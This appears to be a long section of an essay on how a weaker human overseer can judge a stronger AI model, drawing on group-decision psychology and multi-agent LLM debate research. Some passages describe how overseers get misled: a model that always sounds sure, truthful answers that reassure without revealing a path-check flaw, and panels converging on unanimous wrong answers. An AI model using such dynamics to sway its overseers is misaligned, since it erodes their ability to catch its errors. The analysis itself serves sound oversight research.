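*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether a second round improves forecasts. Panels of three models forecast 202 events whose outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. When the three were different models with the same background information, their error fell by about 4%, measured by log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happens. Panels of three copies of one model got slightly worse, but the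 difference could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that rounds help. Only one of the four kinds of panel showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.017), and it would not be significant after the simplest correction for running four tests. Schneider and Schramm also gave each member of some panels different facts, to see whether the models would pool them. But the facts did not improve forecasts even before the exchange, so there was little worth pooling.

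Three copies of a model may gain little from exchanging answers because they make the same mistakes. Giving them different personas does not change this much. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, simulated experts played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points before they saw any feedback and by 0.5 points afterwards. The same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Treating the narrow spread within the final panel as a sign of certainty would therefore miss most of the disagreement, which was between the models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

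They also describe a case in which the group drew an expert away from the right answer. The panels had to estimate the average ransom that victims of a cyberattack pay when the attackers have help from AI of varying ability. For attacks without that help, the briefing gave $550,000 as the average among victims who pay, and said that 30% pay. The question was meant to be about those who pay, but its wording was ambiguous, and four of the five experts played by Claude Opus 4.1 multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth answered $575,000 for attackers with the least capable AI. After reading in the summary that one expert's estimate was notably higher, it came down to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. The corresponding expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had read the question differently.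 The problem was the question's wording, and a second round of answers to the same question could only hide it by reducing the disagreement. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

### Giving panel members something different to say

If copies of a model agree too easily because they have read the same material, one remedy is to give them different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built panels from three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and gave them up to 20 documents on each of 250 questions from a prediction market. In one version, every copy read all the documents. In the other, all three read the same half, and each received a private share of the rest. These copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

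With identical documents, a single exchange cut the disagreement between the copies by about three quarters, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Their average squared error was 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 they would have scored by always giving the share of these events that happened as their forecast. With private documents, the copies stayed further apart and their error was 0.165.

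Most of that gain appeared before the panelists exchanged anything. When panelists with private documents answered only once, the panel's error was 0.170, and the further drop to 0.165 was too small to rule out chance. A third round brought another small gain that could also be due to chance. Li and colleagues think the benefit runs out once the useful private documents have reached everyone.

Having the panel exchange arguments but not probabilities also tests Dalkey's idea of weakening the pull of the median. When every copy read everything, withholding the probabilities lowered the error on these questions from 0.182 to 0.165, as low as with private documents. On a second set of 231 questions, it made almost no difference, with an error of 0.243 either way, while private documents lowered the error to 0.221. Hiding the numbers may sometimes prevent copying, but it can't give the copies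 separate evidence, as private documents do.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the others already say. This is a reason to want an overseer's opinion even when the model is better at the task. But the opinion is independent only if the overseer forms it before reading the model's. A code reviewer could choose and run a few tests before reading the model's account of the program, then compare that account with the results.

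## Discussion in pairs and groups: when the better-informed person prevails

In the experiment by Girard and colleagues, seeing one another's answers barely helped students with the card puzzle. Groups that can talk do far better. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 70% to 80% of people solved the standard version of this puzzle in small discussion groups, compared with 10% to 20% alone. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) directly compared discussion with the mere sharing of answers, using another reasoning problem. The counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

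Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, use the sum 5 + 5 × 5 to illustrate the difference between hearing someone's answer and hearing their reason. If you say 50 and half your friends say 30, how much you should worry depends on how good your friends are at arithmetic. If one of them reminds you that multiplication comes first, you can check that rule without knowing anything about the friend. Overseers often can't tell how reliable a model is on a given question, so a reason they can check is much more useful to them than the answer alone.

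### When one correct member is enough

According to Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. The book concentrates on problems with high *demonstrability*, meaning that someone who has the right answer can easily show others that it is right. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for this, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise:

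1. The group agrees on a system for finding the answer, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to work the answer out.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a right answer when they see one.

When the right answer is obvious once someone explains it, a group usually adopts it if even one member has it, a pattern called "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a correct member usually needs the support of a second. Juries can rarely prove a verdict right, and the largest faction tends to win.

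How often a group is right depends heavily on how many of its members must be correct for the group to choose the right answer. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, independently of the others. The group will be right 67% of the time if one correct member is enough, 26% if it takes two, and 6% if it takes a majority.

An overseer and a model can't settle a disagreement by majority because there are only two of them. In the earlier example, the overseer is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 80%, with independent errors, so they disagree on 44% of questions. Each time they disagree, one of them is right. If that one could always demonstrate the correct answer to the other, the pair would be right 92% of the time, compared with 80% if the overseer always followed the model. Whether a weak overseer can add anything therefore depends on whether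 correct answers can be demonstrated.

Whether the better-informed person prevails also depends on who is listening. A reviewer who knows how programs compare text will see the problem with "/safedir-private" as soon as someone mentions it, while another reviewer may need to see the wrong file open.

Some answers can be demonstrated only through testing. In one of Laughlin's tasks, groups try to guess a secret rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds". They see a card that fits the rule, say the four of diamonds, and might guess "fours". They then play the four of spades and learn that it doesn't fit. Nobody can prove in advance which guess is best, so groups often test the one with the most support. But only wrong guesses can fail a test, so a correct member is very likely to prevail in the end. More rounds help because each one brings a new fact from outside the group.

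### Arguments or confidence

A person with the right answer might prevail just by sounding surer than everyone else. To see whether arguments could work without this difference in confidence, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

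Each student then read a short printed argument from an earlier participant that didn't indicate how confident its author had been. Students with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18 of the 40 cases (45%) in which they read an argument for it. None of the students with the right answer switched in the 35 cases in which they read an argument for the wrong one.

A larger online experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people said it was impossible to tell. After reading the argument for the correct answer, 65 of 166 people who had given that wrong answer switched. Those who had been more confident were no less likely to switch.

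To test whether the argument had worked because it sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which really is impossible to tell. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was swayed by the old argument, which no longer applied. At least on a short problem, people could tell a valid argument from an invalid one that was worded almost identically.

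When other students discussed the original problem in groups of three to five, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in the analysis with at least one correct member adopted the right answer, though in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. (The analysis left out one group that had a correct member but settled on a different answer, because it had a defensible reason: a widower, for example, might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

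Of the 55 students whose groups got the right answer, 31 then solved two new problems of the same type on their own, including one where the answer was "cannot be determined". Researchers could test overseers in a similar way. A reviewer who can spot the same kind of flaw in another program has probably understood the model's explanation, but one who can't may simply have agreed with it.

Confidence has mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs solve easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident person's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong. In a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't very sure of it. Some of them may have guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question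 and had no argument to offer. But guessing can't explain the result on one of the problems that Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds, about a stamp collector's trades, because the children with the right answer had explained it properly. They convinced only 8 of 13 groups, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems.

Discussion can also fail when the listeners lack a concept they need. Levin and Druyan found in 1993 that discussion made children worse at a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the wrong answer may have had quite sensible arguments, given what children of that age know. An overseer could similarly lack the concepts needed to judge much of what a much stronger model says.

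### Facts that only one person knows

A correct argument can't help a group if nobody mentions the fact it depends on. Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. Six facts favour Ann and three favour Beth. Everyone knows all three facts favouring Beth, but each person knows only two of the six favouring Ann, and each knows a different two. Each person therefore sees Beth ahead by three to two, although Ann is ahead by six to three. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The group can discover that Ann is ahead only if its members mention facts the others don't know.

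Groups often fail to find the right answer when the information they need is split among their members, a situation called a hidden profile. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the information.

Stasser and Titus, who introduced the design in 1985, suggested that shared facts come up more often because more people can mention them. In a group of three, if each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Longer discussions should narrow this gap. If each person has five such chances, the figures rise to more than 99% and 83%. Levine and Smith report that the bias towards shared information weakens when a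 discussion goes on for some time.

Groups also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones once someone has mentioned them, which chance alone doesn't explain. Shared facts are easier to remember, and other members can confirm them, which makes them seem more trustworthy. People also rate themselves and each other as more competent when they discuss what everyone already knows, so a conversation can feel productive even if nobody brings up the important fact.

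An overseer who asks only about what it already suspects is likely to be reassured by truthful answers without learning what it needs to know. Suppose a reviewer knows that the server has a folder called "/safedir-private", and the model knows that its function compares only the opening characters of a path. Neither fact is alarming by itself. The reviewer asks about a trick they have heard of, typing ".." to move up out of a folder. The model truthfully answers that the function works out the full path first, so the trick fails. They could go through several more familiar attacks this way, and the reviewer would be more reassured each time.

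The bias is also weaker when members know who is an expert on what, when a leader repeats the unshared facts, and when the group believes that its task has a demonstrably correct answer. A reviewer could imitate some of this by first describing the server, then asking the model what else it knows about the function. This relies on the model to volunteer the fact, and members of these groups left out much of what they knew even though they mostly had no reason to hide it.

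### Two people comparing confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied how well two people can combine what they see. Each pair saw two displays, one after the other, for less than a tenth of a second each. Both displays contained six striped patches, but one patch in one of them had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display they thought contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

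A person's *sensitivity*, *s*, measures how well they detect small differences in contrast. Let *d* be the true difference, positive if the odd patch is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. Each person's impression is *d* plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and *s* is proportional to 1/σ. In the model that fitted the results, each person communicates their confidence, which is their impression divided by σ, and the pair chooses the second display if the sum of the two values is positive.

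Taking *s* as equal to 1/σ, the first person's confidence averages *s*₁*d* and the second's averages *s*₂*d*. The random error in each now has a standard deviation of 1, because each person has divided by their own σ. The total therefore averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂)*d*, and its error has a standard deviation of √2 if the two errors are independent. So the pair performs like one person with sensitivity

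(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

If the first person is the more sensitive, the pair does better than that person alone only if (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 > *s*₁. Rearranging gives

*s*₂ > (√2 − 1)*s*₁ ≈ 0.41*s*₁.

A pair does better than its stronger member alone only if the weaker member has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Suppose the stronger person is right 84% of the time at some level of contrast. With an equally good partner, the pair is right 92% of the time. With a partner who has a fifth of the sensitivity, and would be right 58% of the time alone, the pair is right 80% of the time. For the pair to improve on 84%, the partner would have to be right more than about 66% of the time alone.

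The weaker partner does harm because their confidence contains as much random error as the stronger partner's but less information. If the pair weighted each person's confidence in proportion to that person's sensitivity, their joint sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below *s*₁. But a listener who hears "fairly sure" can't tell how good the speaker's eyesight is. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, use the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire can be confident because the foot seemed to be well over the line or because they had a clear view, and the other umpire can't tell which.

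In the 2010 experiments, pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better member. When the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one person's display, the advantage disappeared, and most pairs below the 41% threshold did worse than their better member. Pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. Pairs who could talk outperformed their better member even when they never learned the right answer, which is encouraging for overseers, who usually don't learn it either.

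This formula implies that an overseer far weaker than a model should accept the model's answers. The overseer would then no longer try to catch the model's errors, and would be relying on the model to report its confidence honestly.

### When the more confident person is wrong

Choosing the more confident person's answer may help even when the pair never talks. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had people do the contrast task alone and rate their confidence, then paired them for analysis. For each question, Koriat took the answer of the more confident member, after adjusting for how confident each person was in general. These answers were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of the pair.

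Koriat then used questions that most people get wrong, including pairs of irregular lines chosen so that the shorter one looked longer to most people.

| Task | Better member alone | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast task | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines most people judged correctly | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines most people judged wrongly | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |

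On the misleading lines, the more confident answer was right only half as often as the less confident one. The same happens with general knowledge. When two people disagree about a country's capital, the more confident one is more likely to be right if the choice is between Oslo and Copenhagen for Norway, but more likely to be wrong if it is between Canberra and Sydney for Australia.

Koriat proposes that people answer a question by drawing on a few clues from a common stock, and feel confident when the clues agree. Suppose 70% of the clues that come to mind favour Sydney, and each person considers three at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour. About 78% of people will choose Sydney. All three clues will agree for 44% of those people, but for only 12.5% of the people who choose Canberra. On this account, confidence indicates which answer is popular, so it is a good guide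 to the truth only when the popular answer is right.

*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) found that discussion made such mistakes worse. Forty pairs of students judged lines separately and then discussed them. Their joint decisions were more accurate than their separate ones on lines that most people judged correctly and less accurate on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When the joint decision on a misleading line was wrong, average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. A second experiment, with true-or-false questions about geography, showed the same pattern.

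When the students disagreed about the lines, they chose the more confident member's answer only 58% of the time, so confidence alone did not decide the result. Koriat suggests that the arguments they exchanged also pushed them towards the popular answer. Students gave reasons such as "this line has an additional segment", which did not prove the answer. They could have settled the matter with a device for measuring curved lines, but the experiment didn't provide one.

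So an overseer would need to know whether a question is misleading before deciding how much to trust people's confidence. In The Psychologist, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asks whether any cue could reveal this in advance. Confidence and agreement cannot, because both can be high on misleading questions.

### Ignoring good advice

Overseers can also fail by paying too little attention to a model that is right. In a *judge–adviser* experiment, which Bolger and colleagues describe as the simplest form of opinion revision, one person makes a judgment, hears advice and may then revise. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moves towards the adviser:

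(final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

If an overseer thinks a bug affects 400 users, the model's estimate is 800, and the overseer moves to 520, the overseer has given the model's estimate a weight of 120/400, or 30%. People commonly give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency that Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting in 2000.

The stronger the model, the more accuracy an overseer loses by giving its advice too little weight. Suppose the overseer's average squared error is 100 and the two parties' errors are independent and average zero. If the model is no better than the overseer, putting 30% weight on its answer reduces the error to 58, close to the 50 that equal weighting would give. If the model's average squared error is only 25, the same 30% weight leaves the overseer at 51, while a weight of 80% would give 20 and simply copying the model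 would give 25.

Good reasons don't always overcome this reluctance. In the bat-and-ball experiment, students kept their wrong answer in 22 of the 40 cases in which they read a sound argument against it. A second overseer may not help either. Bownds (2012), in *When two heads are worse than one*, quotes a study by Minson and Mueller in which pairs gave outside advice less weight than individuals did. The pairs were more confident in their own estimates, but no better at judging whether the adviser's were more accurate. If they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

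Over further rounds, the overseer can go from trusting the model too little to trusting it too much. If the model repeats an estimate of 800 and the overseer moves 30% of the remaining distance each time, the overseer reaches 733 after five rounds, which gives the model's estimate a total weight of 83%. That is close to ideal if the model's estimates are as good as in the example above, but the overseer would move just as far if the number were made up.

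### A partner who always sounds sure

The pairs who beat their better member could do so because their confidence varied with what they had seen. A strong model can write fluently and confidently whether or not it is right, especially if its training rewarded answers that people approved of. Suppose two equally good partners are each right 84% of the time, but one always expresses overwhelming certainty. Under the formula for pairs, the sum of their confidences then always favours that partner, so the pair always adopts that partner's answer and is right 84% of the time instead of 92%.

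An overseer who notices this can ignore the model's tone, but is then in much the same position as the pairs who could exchange only their choices. Asking the model for a probability might restore some of the lost information if the model is well calibrated on similar questions. Even then, a model trained on human writing may have learned to rely on some of the same misleading clues as the overseer. It could be sincerely confident that a faulty check works for the same reason that the reviewer finds the check convincing.

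Arguments are a better substitute, since the printed ones in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues worked without any sign of confidence. But the arguments for wrong answers came from people who had made an honest mistake on a short puzzle and had no training in persuasion. No one with the right answer switched to a wrong one, but this may not hold when a model argues for a false answer about a long program.

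## Opinion dynamics: who moves whom

In the earlier example, the overseer kept moving 30% of the way towards the model's estimate of 800, while the model never revised its own. Usually both parties revise their estimates. *Opinion dynamics* is the study of where opinions end up when people keep adjusting to one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot described its simplest model in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's, and the weights never change.

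### Two parties averaging

Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a program is faulty at 0.3, and a model puts it at 0.9. In each round, the overseer gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.4 and its own a weight of 0.6. The model gives the overseer's estimate a weight of only 0.1. After one round, the overseer is at

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54,

and the model is at 0.84. The next two rounds take them to 0.66 and 0.81, then to 0.72 and 0.795. The gap halves each time, and both end up at 0.78.

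The overseer always moves four times as far as the model, because it yields four times as much of the same gap. Of the 0.6 between them at the start, it therefore covers 0.48 and the model 0.12. If the overseer gives the model weight *u* and the model gives the overseer weight *v*, they settle at

(*v* × overseer's start + *u* × model's start)/(*u* + *v*).

The formula doesn't take into account whether the program is actually faulty. The conversation moves the overseer from 0.3 to 0.78 either way, which is most of the way to the right answer if the program is faulty and much further from it if the program is sound. If the two weights were swapped, the overseer and the model would settle at 0.42. Halving both weights would slow them down but still leave them at 0.78, since only the ratio of the weights matters. If the model never yields, the overseer ends up at 0.9 however little weight it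 gives the model, provided they talk for long enough.

In the first example, the model's starting estimate ends up with 80% of the influence. That would be ideal for the pair in the earlier advice example, where the model's average squared error was a quarter of the overseer's. But the weights describe how readily each party gives way, so they would be the same on a question that the overseer understood better.

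DeGroot's listener counts a repeated estimate again every round, even when it carries no new information, whereas a perfect reasoner in the agreement theorems would not respond to it. The overseer even hears some of its own opinion back, because the AI model has already moved slightly towards that opinion.

In later models, people can ignore opinions too far from their own. If the overseer and the AI model both disregard any estimate more than 0.5 from their own, these two never move. *From Debate to Decision* draws an analogy between language models exchanging answers and both kinds of opinion model. Real listeners also respond to how sure the other person seems. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 people another person's answer and confidence on 15 factual questions and built a model from how they revised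 their answers. In that model, a group's opinions can converge or split over repeated interactions.

### When a large group gets it right

In 2010 the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when DeGroot's averaging leads a large group to the truth. Their result applies when people's starting estimates have independent errors that average zero, and everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly. The group then settles on a weighted average of the starting estimates, with each person's weight called their *influence*. As the group grows, this average approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

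To see why, suppose each starting estimate has variance σ². The final average then has variance σ² times the sum of the squared influences. Because influences add up to 1, this sum can't exceed the largest influence, so the error shrinks to zero if the largest influence does. But if one person keeps 20% of the influence, the standard deviation of the group's error never falls below 0.2σ, no matter how many people join. With a thousand people of equal influence, it would be about 0.03σ.

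When there are only two parties, one of them must have at least half the influence, so they can't meet the condition. Meeting it also doesn't help a group of any size whose members all lean the same way, because their errors don't cancel.

### Two experiments that seem to conflict

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens to a crowd when its members see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Students estimated each answer five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

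When the students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more alike and they grew more confident, but the error of the group as a whole did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, which would mislead anyone who used that range to judge where the truth lay.

The individual students must have improved, though. For squared errors,

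group's error = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. Say the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average of 90 has a squared error of 100, while their own squared errors average 1,000 and their diversity is 900. If they move to 80 and 100, the group's error is still 100, but the average individual error has fallen to 200. In Zurich, diversity fell sharply while the group's error hardly changed, so the average individual error must have fallen too. Some of the extra confidence may therefore have been justified. For oversight this matters more than the crowd's average, since an overseer is one individual who has to give a verdict.

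The statistics are also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each condition produced only 24 group answers, from 12 groups with two questions each, and estimates within a group aren't independent once its members have seen each other's. In so small a sample, the lack of a significant improvement is poor evidence that there was none. In a footnote, Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average.

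The choice of average complicates this further. When students first guessed Switzerland's population density, a few guessed far too high, so the ordinary average was 2,644, when the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, in which a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low, was 132. On all six questions, the ordinary average was too high and the geometric mean too low. The experimenters scored groups by the geometric mean but showed them the ordinary average. Students therefore saw an inflated number, which happened to pull guesses towards the truth because most were too low.

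*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment on how social influence affects the accuracy of a group's average answer. The experimenters randomly assigned people to answer without influence, in a decentralised network or in a centralised one. In a decentralised network everyone has a similar number of contacts, while in a centralised one a single person is visible to all the others. Influence made the average more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

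If everyone in a decentralised network adjusted equally to each other's estimates, the average would stay the same. The average improved because people with more accurate estimates tended to move less, as Dalkey's holdouts did. If the true answer is 100 and two people start at 110 and 210, they settle at 160 when they give each other equal weight. If the first gives the second a weight of 0.1 and the second gives the first 0.4, they settle at 130. With those weights reversed, they settle at 190. In a centralised network, the person in the middle gets most of the influence, whether or not they know anything about the question.

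Influence makes a group more accurate when it goes to the more accurate members, and less accurate when it goes to someone who is merely prominent or stubborn. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. For example, a prominent person whose estimate is too high can help a group that starts out too low.

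*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes using people's reluctance to change their answers to improve a group's estimate, instead of counting everyone equally. This makes sense if people resist because they know something. An overseer would be wrong to apply this rule to a language model, which may hold its position for reasons unrelated to the question.

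Most of the benefit may also come early. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), groups of six people guessed proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.9 at first, 10.0 after one exchange and 9.8 after two.

### Copies of a model: debate or vote

Researchers often have several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, then take a majority vote. They call this *multi-agent debate*, though no copy has to defend an assigned side and no overseer decides who won. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the exchange and how much from the vote.

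The theory treats each copy's belief much like an urn of balls. Suppose each urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball at random, announces that answer and puts the ball back. Every copy then adds one ball to its urn for each answer announced, including its own. With five copies, an average of three announcements are right, so each urn ends up with an average of nine right balls out of 15, the same 60% it started with.

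In a single exchange, the share of right balls rises to 73% if all five announce the right answer and falls to 40% if none does. Over many questions, the gains and losses cancel. The share is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next round always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Voting improves accuracy when the copies' errors are independent. If five copies are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With enough copies, the majority is almost always right, as long as each copy is more likely to give the right answer than any other. But once the copies have heard the same announcements, their errors are no longer independent. Each is still right 60% of the time, but if they all come to agree, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, and the exchange has removed the benefit of voting.

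This is roughly what happened when five copies of each of two small models took seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any exchange | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's decline comes from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% with an immediate vote to 67% with a vote after five rounds. The exchange helped slightly on some other tests. On common-sense questions, for instance, Qwen scored 83.0% with an immediate vote and 85.7% after two rounds.

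The proof assumes that each copy's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the copies it hears, including itself. This holds when identical copies all hear one another, but it can fail when each hears only its neighbours in a line or a ring. A bigger assumption is that the copies only count answers, so a valid argument has no more effect than a lucky guess.

To check the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual copies over five rounds, before any vote. Qwen stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, and Llama rose from 63.4% to 69.8% on arithmetic in a single round, though they describe the results as essentially flat. A single copy of Qwen, working alone, got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, but the copies averaged only 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate. This suggests that the first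 exchange sharply reduced accuracy, which wouldn't be expected under a martingale either.

Some earlier evidence that debate beats voting may come from errors in extracting the models' answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0% when an older method extracted the final answer from the text. When the experimenters asked for the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

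### When an exchange can beat the vote

A martingale arises because right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Choi and colleagues broke this symmetry by freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was right, which set the rate of corruption to zero. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. This method requires the answer key. A practical substitute, in which copies sometimes adopt the previous round's majority answer, reached 75.8%, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than an immediate vote.

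Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that exchange beats voting under different assumptions. In their theory, an answer depends on a *concept*, a way of understanding the question. For the function that should open files only in "/safedir", the wrong concept is that it compares folders, and the right one is that it compares strings of characters. They assume that the right concept makes right answers more likely, and that at least one copy's first answer fits that concept better than it fits any other. The copies then infer from each other's answers which concept is most likely, so one well-reasoned answer can shift the whole group.

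In this theory, unlike in the urn model, the content of an answer matters. But each copy must be able to judge how well an answer fits each concept, which is much like requiring demonstrability. The proof also assumes that the copies' answers are independent once the concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if copies refer to one another, which is hard to avoid in a debate.

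Their results are also mixed. They used groups of seven copies of a model to judge answers on six sets of tasks, making 22 comparisons between debate and voting. Debate scored higher in 15, lower in six and the same in one, but most of the differences were smaller than the reported margins of error. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 77.8% to 81.8% on a test of judging instruction-following, but lowered Llama's by almost eight points on a reasoning test. On one benchmark of difficult judgments, most groups had either all seven copies right or all seven wrong within two rounds.

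Confidence can also make right answers count for more. The earlier urn held six right balls and four wrong ones. Suppose three copies announce the right answer and two the wrong one. If the right copies are more confident, so that each adds 0.8 of a ball while each wrong copy adds 0.5, the share of right balls rises from 60% to about 63%. If the wrong copies are more confident, as people were when wrong on Koriat's misleading questions, swapping the two weights lowers the share to about 57%. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that belief in the right answer rises on average when higher confidence goes with being right.

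They trained copies of two models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use one another's reports. They also changed the starting answers by generating ten and keeping five that included as many distinct answers as possible. With this selection, the chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But selecting for variety can reduce the right answer's share. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are different errors, the selection keeps both errors, and that share drops from 80% to 60%.

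With both changes, debate beat majority voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The training used correct answers, which gave these models an advantage over an untrained group that only voted. But models trained only to pick the best answer, without the reward for honest confidence, did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Varied starting answers seem to matter less, since in ordinary debates the correlation between initial variety and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

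Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theories are compatible because exchange is neutral among equals but can correct errors when one participant has an informative answer and the others respond to it. They therefore appoint one model as leader. The leader first answers alone, then consults others one at a time only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest that it was unsure.

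Suppose the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, the models it consults offer sound reasoning on half of those, and hearing that reasoning makes the leader 20 percentage points more likely to be right. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or three percentage points. This assumes that consulting does no harm when no model has the right answer. An overseer could take the leader's role, but it would never consult the models on questions where it was confident but wrong.

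### Unanimous and wrong

*From Debate to Decision* used three different models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They answered 4,158 multiple-choice questions on eight subjects, then revised their answers over three further rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they finished with the same wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics.

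In all, the three models finished unanimous and wrong on 586 questions, and they had disagreed at the start on about four fifths of these. They finished unanimous and right on 3,434, so a unanimous answer was wrong about 15% of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told which unanimous ones to doubt.

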